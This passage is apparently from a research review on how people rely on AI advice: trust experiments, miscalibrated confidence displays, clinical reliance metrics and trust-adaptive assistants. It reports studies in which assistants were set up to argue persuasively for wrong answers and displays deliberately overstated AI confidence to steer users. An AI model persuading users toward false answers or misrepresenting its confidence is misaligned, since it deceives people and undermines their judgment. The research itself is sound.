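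Behaviour changed more. Among people who had the worst advisor and did not know its accuracy, switching rose from 22% of transcripts to 31%. Among those who did know, it rose from 14% to 23%, and they lost 6.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.4. Telling people the advisor's accuracy had almost eliminated the loss in the main experiment, but it did not when they had first stated an expectation.

Bhattacharya and colleagues had worried that people would adjust their actions to fit the beliefs they had just reported, and this may have happened. They changed the payment and the timing together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes, and each group had only about 30 people. Still, regularly asking users how accurate they think a system is could change the behaviour being studied.

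### Assistants that are always wrong

Unlike the AI in the lie-detection experiment, which gave only its answer, chat assistants can also argue for their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to resist an assistant that keeps arguing for wrong answers.

Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

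Participants learned the right answer after every conversation in the first experiment (123 students) and never in the second (128 students). For the fifth conversation in both, the researchers chose a question that the participant had been very unsure about. In the third experiment (420 students), they assigned feedback at random and chose the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong in that last conversation. The table shows how many people switched to the assistant's answer.

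| Last question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant any less persuasive. (The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance.) With feedback, people did learn, but many of those who were unsure of their answer still gave in to an assistant that had been wrong every time.

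Feedback also made some people more likely to give up a right answer. On the last question of the third experiment, people started with the right answer and the assistant argued for a wrong one, so RSR is the share who did not switch. Among people whose assistant had always been right before, RSR was 62% without feedback and 33% with it. Those who got feedback switched more often because they had learned that the assistant had a perfect record. Trusting such an assistant can be sensible, but a measure based on outcomes would count the result as worse reliance.

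### Ratings that changed when behaviour did not

After the last conversation, participants rated the assistant. In the first experiment, the assistant that had always been wrong scored 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right. Participants also said that the wrong one had made incorrect statements much more often (5.6 against 3.0). Yet 61% had just switched to its answer.

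That contrast is less stark than it looks. People who are very unsure will often change their minds without any persuasion, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also gave their ratings after learning the answer to the last question, so some low ratings may reflect a mistake they discovered only after following the advice.

The second experiment is better evidence of a gap between belief and action, because its participants were never told the right answers. They still estimated that the assistant that was always wrong made more incorrect statements than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0), but they switched to its final answer just as often. Their reliability ratings for the two did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong as less persuasive and more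 deceptive, but did not estimate that it had made more errors. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's judgments often reflected the advisor's quality when their behaviour did not. This fits the results, although the judgments that reflected it varied between experiments.

People could also respond well to individual arguments without becoming wary of the assistant. When participants without feedback disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations of the third experiment, on questions they had felt confident about, they switched 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. But people who had resisted several false arguments were no more likely to resist the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

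The assistant's arguments had an effect separate from its track record. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer. On the last question, 42% of those who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who saw a hint. Even after feedback showed that the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, 21% of the conversation group and 6% of the hint group still switched. A notice about the assistant's accuracy would not make its arguments less convincing.

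In the fourth experiment, some people discussed the questions with an AI and others with another participant, and all received feedback. When the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations, people estimated that the AI and the human had made incorrect statements about equally often. But 90% switched to the AI's last answer and only 51% to the human's. Human advisors often gave poor explanations even for right answers, which may account for much of the difference. People also rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3), so in this case trust predicted behaviour better than estimated error rates did.

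Reported trust is still only a rough guide to whether people follow an AI's advice. In the fact-checking experiment mentioned at the start, the correlation between the two was about 0.43. If both measures followed a bell curve, a designer who assumed that people with above-average trust scores on the questionnaire also follow the AI more than average would be right about 64% of them, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

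These experiments probably exaggerate how often people would follow bad advice when something important was at stake. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and the first three experiments used students at one university. The assistants were also set up to argue for false answers, which may have made their arguments more convincing than those of a system that is simply mistaken.

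### Better behaviour without much change in confidence

Paying people for correct answers can improve how they use advice while barely changing their stated confidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and those with access to the AI could ask for its advice on each of six questions.

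One of the five experiments, with 812 people, also recorded confidence. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | Right answers | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Requests for advice (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 29.6 | None possible |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 37.7 | None possible |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 75.9 | 5.44 |
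| AI available, payment | 17% | 73.5 | 4.93 |

With the AI available, payment led people to ask for less advice and get more answers right. Their confidence fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, so a designer who measured only confidence would have missed the improvement. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own final answers, so it does not show whether payment changed their beliefs about the AI.

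The improvement also does not show that people became better at judging advice, because using less advice helps when almost all of it is wrong. Even with payment, people who could consult the AI were right about half as often as people who could not, and they remained extremely overconfident. Marcoccia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reminded a new group about the payment before every question. Requests for advice fell from 5.27 to 4.53, and right answers rose from 11% to 16%.

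### Overstated confidence that helped people decide

A system can also improve people's choices by giving them a less accurate impression of the AI. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* by changing how confident the advice appeared.

They first collected data from about 250 people on four tasks, including identifying cities from photographs and spotting sarcasm in online comments. Participants placed a marker on a scale between two answers, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

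People used this advice too little, moving their markers only about half the time. Their average accuracy on the four tasks rose from between 64% and 73% before the advice to between 74% and 77% after it, but it was still lower than the accuracy of the advice.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict when people would move their marker and how far. They used it to find a new way of displaying the AI's confidence that would lead to more accurate final answers. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. It takes the log-odds of the AI's confidence in that answer, *L*, and displays a new confidence with log-odds of:

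α × *L* + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, it shows 60% confidence as 80%, and 80% confidence as 92%.

In tests with hundreds of people, overstating the AI's confidence made final answers more accurate and more confident, probably because people had been giving good advice too little weight and the exaggeration made up for it. If the AI were less accurate than its users, overstating its confidence could easily make their answers worse. Participants received no feedback, so they had no opportunity to learn that the display was misleading.

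Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their method can mislead users and said it was not suitable for practical use. Later researchers have been more concerned about the dangers of distorted confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes it as a risk and examines whether people can notice it. In the 2026 blood-cell image experiment, however, an AI that understated its confidence improved people's calibration when they later worked without it. Since overstated confidence helped with immediate decisions, a designer may have to choose between improving those decisions and improving people's later estimates.

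### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz published an experiment on how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own information. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

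An invented case shows why the overlap matters. Suppose half of a certain group of patients have a disease. From one patient's X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 70%, and so does the AI. If the two estimates came from independent evidence, the odds would multiply:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 5.4, or a probability of about 84%

But if both estimates come from the same shadow on the image, the AI has added no new evidence and the answer is still 70%. A radiologist who knew exactly how accurate the AI is could still get this wrong, because accuracy doesn't measure how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own.

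Later work suggests that beliefs are only part of the explanation. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate. But they also kept giving weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

Radiologists may also come to accept more advice as they gain experience with a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year.

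This could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good system or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Rejection rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Some evidence suggests that the radiologists were not always right to disagree with the AI. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologists and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. But a clot may have cleared before the second scan, so this does not establish that the first diagnosis was wrong.

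### The case for correcting beliefs

A belief can be useful beyond the task in which someone formed it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every ten points by which a person's estimate of its accuracy was higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher. People's beliefs about the AI also predicted whether they accepted its answers. (The paper's abstract says that confidence in their own ability mattered as well, while its introduction says that it did not once beliefs were taken into account.)

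This transfer helps when the AI is about equally good at both tasks and is a problem otherwise. If someone's estimate rises by 30 points because the AI is excellent at grammar, their starting estimate for travel planning will be 9 to 12 points higher, even if the AI's travel advice is poor.

Experience corrects such errors slowly. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get seven answers out of ten right. They then see ten new answers, of which four are right. The ideal new estimate is:

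(7 + 4) ÷ (10 + 10) = 55%

A person who moves their estimate of the AI's accuracy half as far ends up at 62.5%. If they are right 60% of the time on their own, they will keep following the AI when they should have stopped.

The other main argument for correcting beliefs is that it respects the user's judgment. An honest statement about the AI's accuracy leaves people free to weigh its advice against information the system lacks, and to disagree. Correcting beliefs also does not require the system to identify which of its answers are wrong. In the lie-detection experiment, one sentence about the worst advisor's accuracy prevented most of the harm its advice would otherwise have done.

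### The case for correcting actions

Actions determine the outcome. A patient benefits when a doctor rejects an AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever the doctor would say about the AI on a questionnaire. Researchers can also record actions without asking people to describe their own thinking, which avoids inaccurate reports and the risk that asking will change their behaviour.

However, it can be hard to know which actions to encourage. Jones and colleagues could tell people the right answer after each conversation because they already knew it. Users of a chat assistant usually ask about things they don't know, and they may not find out whether the advice was good until much later, if ever. Without that information, a system can make people follow more or less of its advice, but it cannot easily help them choose which advice to follow.

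Aiming only at actions also gives a designer a reason to mislead people. If final accuracy is all that counts, exaggerating a good AI's confidence is an improvement. A user misled this way may carry the false impression over to a task at which the AI is much worse.

On this evidence, people's actions are a better measure of whether a decision aid works than their beliefs, and true information is usually the better way to change those actions. That information should cover particular kinds of cases as well as the overall average, and designers should test whether it changes people's choices. Correcting a belief is most likely to help when it changes whether the person thinks they or the AI is more likely to be right. In the lie-detection experiment, people put the accuracy of their own guesses at about 60%, so learning that an advisor was right 20% of the time gave them a clear reason to ignore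 it. Learning that the best advisor was right 60% of the time did not give them a clear reason to follow it, although they would have scored much higher if they had. They would also have needed to know that their own guesses were right only 37% of the time.

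## Clinical decision support and the cases that simple metrics leave out

RAIR and RSR count only what a person does after disagreeing with an AI, so they miss other effects the AI can have on a doctor's actions. A doctor may stop looking for a problem because the AI agrees with them, follow half of a treatment plan, or order another test. Researchers who study AI as a medical second opinion have proposed measures for some of these cases, but those measures have their own problems.

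### Names for all eight combinations

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues name every combination of first decision, advice and final decision. They write each one as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Code | Name | Bias or effect linked to it | Rate that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency | Shared errors corrected |
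| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithm aversion | Shared errors corrected |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | Conservatism bias | RAIR |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation | RAIR |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias | RSR |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithm aversion | RSR |
| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithm aversion | Shared right answers kept |
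| 111 | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias in later cases | Shared right answers kept |

"Over-reliance" here has the unusual meaning of any case in which a doctor sides with the AI against their own first judgment, so accepting a correction counts as "beneficial over-reliance". The biases in the third column are only possible explanations, because three recorded answers are not enough to tell why someone acted as they did. For example, a doctor who keeps a right answer despite wrong advice may simply know the answer rather than have an aversion to algorithms.

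The scheme's main advantage is that it covers cases where the doctor and the AI agree. Two of its four rates are the same as RAIR and RSR. The other two measure how often doctors correct an error that the AI also made and how often they keep a right answer that the AI also gave.

### Misuse and disuse in six diagnostic tasks

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, use two of these combinations to define misuse and disuse. Misuse is 100, where a doctor gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Disuse is 010, where a doctor keeps a wrong answer although the AI is right. The researchers compare each with the matching success:

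automation bias = log(odds of 100 ÷ odds of 101)

self-anchoring bias = log(odds of 010 ÷ odds of 011)

The odds of a combination are the share of cases with that combination divided by the share without it. A positive automation bias means doctors abandoned right answers after wrong advice more often than they kept them. A positive self-anchoring bias means they rejected corrections more often than they accepted them.

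More than 300 medical professionals took part in the studies, which all used a sequential protocol. Twelve radiologists judged 120 knee scans, seven orthopaedic specialists judged 12 spinal X-rays, and 21 readers interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Another 274 specialists and trainees watched endoscopy videos of the gut in three tasks. The AI was right between 70% and 80% of the time.

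The researchers do not report RAIR or RSR, but both can be estimated from the two bias measures. For RSR, the number of 100 cases divided by the number of 101 cases equals (1 − RSR) ÷ RSR. The same reasoning works for RAIR. The last three columns are probably accurate to within a few percentage points.

| Task | Switched when they disagreed | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
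|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 13% | −2.1 | 1.8 | 14% | 89% | 1.03 |
| Spinal X-rays | 44% | −2.0 | −1.3 | 79% | 88% | 1.67 |
| ECGs | 32% | −1.5 | 0.2 | 45% | 82% | 1.27 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | −1.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 83% | 1.23 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 26% | −1.7 | 0.7 | 33% | 85% | 1.18 |
| Endoscopy, colitis severity | 27% | −1.2 | 0.8 | 31% | 77% | 1.08 |

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza and colleagues conclude that misuse was minimal and that disuse is the more serious barrier. RAIR and RSR partly support this, since doctors rejected most corrections in every task except the X-rays. But for the MRI results, the sum of the two rates suggests a different explanation, which is that the radiologists could barely tell right advice from wrong. They adopted right advice 14% of the time and wrong advice 11% of the time.

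Low automation bias and high self-anchoring bias can both follow from a general reluctance to switch. For doctors on the chance line, the two biases roughly cancel out. Their sum for the radiologists is −0.3, well within the margin of error around zero. Their sum in the X-ray study is −3.3, which suggests real discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, although the study included only 84 decisions.

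The difference matters when choosing a remedy. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analyse the same studies and suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists more aware of the AI's potential. The radiologists alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so accepting all its advice would have raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. They could have gained much more by learning which advice to accept.

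(In *Under what influence*, the radiologists' overall automation bias is much lower, which would put their RSR at about 98%. But that figure lies outside the range of the article's own results for specialists and sub-specialists, while the one in the table lies within it.)

Campagner and colleagues also estimate that AI support helped the radiologists avoid one error in every 19 decisions. But the radiologists' accuracy rose by just under one percentage point, which means about one avoided error in every 100 decisions. The two figures differ because the formula behind the estimate starts from the improvement relative to the differences between doctors, which were small.

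Other doctors have judged AI advice better, so disuse is not inherent to the profession. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos. The AI's opinion influenced them more when it was right (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85), and they performed better with its help than either they or the AI did alone.

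### Mistakes that the AI confirms

When an AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the case counts toward neither RAIR nor RSR, so these metrics can leave out many errors. In the ECG study, the AI was wrong in 30 of every 100 cases, and the figures in *Under what influence* imply that readers ended up wrong in about 21 of those. They had been wrong from the start in nearly 20 and had switched from a right answer in only one or two.

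The RSR of about 82% covers only the ten or so cases in which the reader was right at first. Shared errors probably made up more than half of the readers' final mistakes. The proportion was similar in Rosenbacke's study of recurring ear infections. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost none of the physicians in that study revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and that these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

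Neither study shows that the AI caused the shared errors, since the doctors had made them before seeing any advice. The harm comes from errors that doctors would otherwise have found later. Suppose a doctor makes 40 mistakes that an AI would share. Without the AI, the doctor has doubts, looks again and corrects ten of them. When the AI agrees, the doctor looks again less often and corrects only two. The AI's agreement leaves eight more errors uncorrected, but RAIR and RSR stay the same. The correction rate for shared errors falls from 25% to 5%, but a researcher would notice only by comparing it with the rate in a group that took a second look without advice.

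The knee MRI study suggests that this rate can change with the design of a decision aid. Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists corrected significantly fewer shared errors and had a significantly lower RSR when the AI highlighted the parts of a scan that had influenced it. Among less specialised radiologists, final accuracy was 73% with highlighting and 84% without it. Among sub-specialists, it was 80% with highlighting and 85% without. With only 12 radiologists, the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

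Rosbach and colleagues tested more directly whether experts give extra weight to advice that confirms a mistake. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They then modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

| Relation between the two estimates | Weight on the expert's own | Weight on the AI's |
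|---|---|---|
| Within 15 percentage points, both wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points apart | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the difference as confirmation bias. Experts also tended to be more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI but seemed to weaken the bias, contrary to what the researchers expected.

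The comparison is imperfect because the researchers selected the two groups differently. A case counted as confirmation only if its final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the first two, but the other group had no rule about the direction of errors. The influence of two estimates is also hard to separate when they are close together. The results are consistent with false confirmation but do not establish how strong it is.

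### Changes in confidence as a sign of influence

If a doctor stops investigating because an AI agrees with them, the effect might show up in the doctor's confidence. Campagner and colleagues therefore define AI influence as a system's capacity to change a person's decision or how they feel about it, including how confident they are. They distinguish influence from persuasion, which requires an intention to convince someone.

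Their score for appropriate reliance adds up five kinds of case and divides by the total:

(011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with higher confidence + 000 with lower confidence) ÷ all cases

A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis that the AI shares therefore gets no credit, while one who starts to doubt it does. This fills part of the gap left by RAIR and RSR. However, the doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis gets credit even if the patient still receives that diagnosis. A doctor who was already fully confident in a correct diagnosis gets no credit when the AI agrees, because their confidence rating cannot go any higher.

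The score also depends heavily on how researchers treat missing confidence ratings. The ECG study apparently did not record confidence. Its readers scored 0.17 in *Calibrating Reliance*, which is "insufficient" on that paper's scale, but 0.52 in *Under what influence*, the highest score of any study there. Readers and the AI initially agreed in about 69% of cases, and adding half of that share (0.345) to 0.17 gives about 0.52. The higher score therefore seems to include half of the agreements, and the lower score none.

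Campagner and colleagues then compare the score with what chance would produce and call the result appropriate influence. Their calculation assumes that confidence goes up in half of agreements and down in the other half, although doctors can also leave it unchanged. This assumption can produce strange results. In the X-ray study, appropriate influence was −0.22, nominally worse than chance, even though advice raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, the largest gain in any of the six tasks, and both RAIR and RSR were high.

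They also propose an influence index, which measures how much doctors' agreement with the AI, corrected for chance, changes from their first decisions to their final ones. It was highest for the X-rays (0.27). Like the switch fraction, it rises when people move toward the AI, whether or not the AI is right.

### Advice that doctors follow in part

All eight combinations assume that a doctor either adopts the AI's answer or does not. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, that clinical work rarely fits this assumption. They criticise researchers for judging clinical tools mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They draw on earlier studies, including their own work with intensive-care clinicians, who sometimes chose which parts of a treatment recommendation to follow according to how urgent the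 case was.

Suppose an AI recommends a scan and a high dose of an antibiotic. A doctor who orders the scan but prescribes a lower dose has followed much of the advice. A yes-or-no measure would have to record this as full acceptance or full rejection. Researchers could score each part separately, using weight of advice for the dose, but they would still have to decide how much each part matters.

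Advice can also change what a doctor does next without changing the diagnosis. *Redefining intelligence* describes a Dutch dermatologist who saw an alarmingly high AI score, examined the photograph more closely and decided to see the patient in person. If the dermatologist's diagnosis stayed the same, RAIR might count the case as a rejected correction, even though the AI had prompted the examination. Similarly, Sivaraman and colleagues note that even wrong advice could lead a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that turns out to help.

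This is a fair objection to scoring the diagnosis alone, but extra tests also cost money, cause worry and sometimes lead to unnecessary treatment. A study that credits an AI for useful follow-ups would have to count the useless ones as well.

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* also reports that some cancer clinicians disregarded the AI's treatment advice entirely, while others weighed it case by case and adjusted their plans when they thought it would benefit the patient. Some of those who disagreed with a recommendation could search for a better plan using a separate model that predicted outcomes, which meant they could reject the AI's recommendation and still use AI to make the decision.

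Sivaraman and colleagues add that an AI's role in an experiment may differ from its role in a hospital. An alert that appears after a doctor has entered the right order is useless, even if doctors might rely on the same alert in a study. Explanations that do not improve diagnosis may still help a doctor talk to a patient or justify a decision to colleagues. Doctors may also value AI for retrieving information or preparing presentations, which involve no recommendation to accept or reject.

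Most of this evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it shows such uses exist but not how common they are or whether patients benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest making experiments more realistic, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words, and measuring how well an AI supports the clinician's wider goals. They don't propose abandoning measures of reliance, but they warn against assuming that results for an AI in one role apply to another.

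### When the recorded outcome is only a proxy

Scoring even a simple decision to accept or reject advice requires a standard of correctness. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that an AI usually predicts an outcome that is easy to record, while the person making the decision cares about something broader. One tool for child-welfare workers predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The workers want to know whether the child is in danger now, and some have overridden the tool partly for that reason. If researchers score those decisions by foster-care placement, a justified override can count as under-reliance.

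In an invented example, an AI predicts whether emergency patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. The hospital uses a return as a proxy for serious illness, which is what the doctors care about. The doctors disagree with the AI about 100 patients. They are right about 50 of them, and the AI is right about the other 50. The doctors switch to the AI's answer for 20 of the patients it is right about and five of the patients it is wrong about.

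Now suppose that 20 of the patients whom the doctors rightly judged to be in danger become seriously ill but go to a different hospital. The record shows no return, so the AI's reassuring predictions count as right. The doctors had switched to the AI's prediction for two of these patients and overridden it for the other 18.

| Among 100 disagreements | Judged by actual illness | Judged by recorded returns |
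|---|---|---|
| AI right | 50 | 70 |
| Corrections accepted | 20 | 22 |
| Right answers kept | 45 | 27 |
| RAIR | 40% | 31% |
| RSR | 90% | 90% |
| Right final decisions | 65 | 49 |

The 18 justified overrides appear as rejected corrections, which lowers RAIR by nine points. The effect on accuracy is worse, because according to the record, always following the AI would raise the doctors' right decisions from 49 to 70, when in reality it would lower them from 65 to 50. Guerdan and colleagues warn that organisations may press their staff to follow a tool in this kind of situation.

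A doctor's actions can also make labels misleading. If a doctor treats a patient whom the AI classified as safe, and the treatment prevents a crisis, the record shows no crisis and the AI appears to have been right. Other cases have no label. If doctors dismiss an AI's warning and skip the biopsy, the hospital may never find out who was right. Leaving those cases out could distort both RAIR and RSR, because in all of them the doctor dismissed the AI's warning.

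Guerdan and colleagues do not estimate how many real overrides are justified, and a doctor who believes a label is wrong may be mistaken. Their argument is a reason to check the labels before correcting the doctors. Random label errors can also make doctors seem worse at judging advice than they are. If 10% of the labels in the example were wrong at random, the measured RAIR would be 37% and the measured RSR 87%.

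### What a hospital would need to record

Campagner and colleagues argue that behavioural measures are more objective and reproducible than reports of trust or satisfaction, and less sensitive to context. This is a good reason to prefer even a rough record of decisions to a questionnaire. But a behavioural measure cannot be more objective than its labels, and their own appropriate-reliance score depends partly on self-reported confidence.

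A hospital that wanted to use these measures would need considerably more than a log of accepted and rejected advice:

| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The doctor's diagnosis before the advice appears | To identify disagreements and calculate RAIR and RSR |
| The exact advice shown, including any explanation | To separate the effects of different displays or versions of the AI |
| The final decision, including parts followed and tests ordered | To detect partial reliance and changes in further care |
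| Outcomes from follow-up or from experts who have not seen the advice | To avoid judging doctors by a poor proxy or by the AI's own answer |
| Outcomes for a random sample of agreements | To find errors that the doctor and the AI share |
| Similar cases that doctors review twice without AI | To estimate how many shared errors they would have corrected anyway |

Confidence ratings before and after the advice would help show whether agreement makes doctors surer of their mistakes. The hospital would also need many cases, because misuse can be rare. The 1,440 decisions in the knee MRI study probably contained only about 20 instances.

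Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may also lower accuracy. In the ECG study, Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned 21 readers to answer first and 23 to see the AI's diagnosis from the start. Readers who answered first were 63% to 69% accurate in the end, depending on their experience and whether they had seen explanations. The others were 82% to 83% accurate, well above the AI's 70%. The gap is surprisingly large for such small groups, and it may not appear elsewhere. Still, a hospital could limit the risk by asking for a first diagnosis in only a random sample of cases.

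## Assistants that adapt to a user's trust and the choice of a live target

Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR once an experiment is over and they know every right answer. But an assistant that adapts to its user needs a live target, meaning a quantity it can measure and respond to while the user is still working. One candidate is the user's trust. The assistant could argue for its advice when trust is low and point out possible flaws when trust is high.

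### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this idea on two tasks. Members of the public answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patients. Without AI advice, the first group was right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Each person worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help with the task.

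The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a confidence level between 50% and 95% for each problem and making the advice right with that probability, so the confidence was calibrated. For the science questions, they also made an overconfident version. The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%.

In a first experiment without any interventions, trust predicted behaviour on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Trust correlated with the switch fraction at 0.80 to 0.95, but these correlations use averages for each level of trust, which hide most of the variation between people and problems.

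Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as a bias that makes decisions worse. Their figures support a narrower claim, that people with more trust switch to the assistant's advice more readily whether it is right or wrong. They therefore follow wrong advice more often and reject right advice less often.

The main experiments compared an assistant that intervened only at certain levels of trust with one that always intervened and one that never did. Each condition had 30 people in the experiment with science questions and 20 in the experiment with doctors. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations in advance. Supporting explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Counter-explanations kept the AI's recommendation but added one or two reasons why it might be wrong. A further experiment, on the science questions only, tested delays without explanations.

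| Intervention | Trust level that triggered it | Effect at that trust level, compared with never intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | 4 or lower | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Ten-second message that the AI was thinking | 4 or lower | Little or no improvement |
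| Ten-second pause before the final decision | 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose |

Over-reliance, under-reliance and accuracy are measured here only on cases where people disagreed with the advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice they adopted, and under-reliance is the share of right advice they rejected.

Intervening every time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the overconfident AI always gave counter-explanations, people with high trust did worse than with no intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. Accuracy was highest in both tasks when the assistant gave supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust.

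The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, for the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy in disagreements was 67.8% with the adaptive assistant and 58.4% without it. The total of over-reliance and under-reliance was 68.2% with it and 83.5% without it. With two options, that total equals 2 minus the sum of RAIR and RSR, so the sum rose from about 1.17 to 1.32 with the adaptive assistant. People seem to have judged the advice better, since a change only in their willingness to switch would not explain this rise.

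Some of this may be due to how the model produced counter-explanations. It answered each question ten times, and the assistant showed a counter-explanation only if at least one of those attempts reached the other answer. People therefore saw counter-explanations only on questions the model answered inconsistently, where it was probably wrong more often.

Comparisons between conditions also call for caution because an intervention can change a person's later trust, so the low-trust moments in one condition may come from different people and problems than those in another. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated rates for each person separately, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust disagreements to include. People who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the experiment with pauses suggests that waiting alone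 can change decisions.

Correcting users' trust was also unusually useful with the simulated AI, because whether it was right on one problem had no bearing on the next. A run of good advice was luck. In ordinary use, such a run may mean that the AI is good at the kind of case the person is working on, and a counter-explanation could then lead them to reject advice they should follow. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

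### Estimating trust without asking

Asking for a rating after every problem made little difference to behaviour. People who gave ratings switched in 48.6% of disagreements, compared with 49.9% for people who did not. This is reassuring, because asking people about their expectations may have changed what they did in the lie-detection experiment. But few users would put up with giving a rating after every decision at work.

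Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One of their five methods moves the estimate up after right advice and down after wrong advice:

new estimate = *r* × (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

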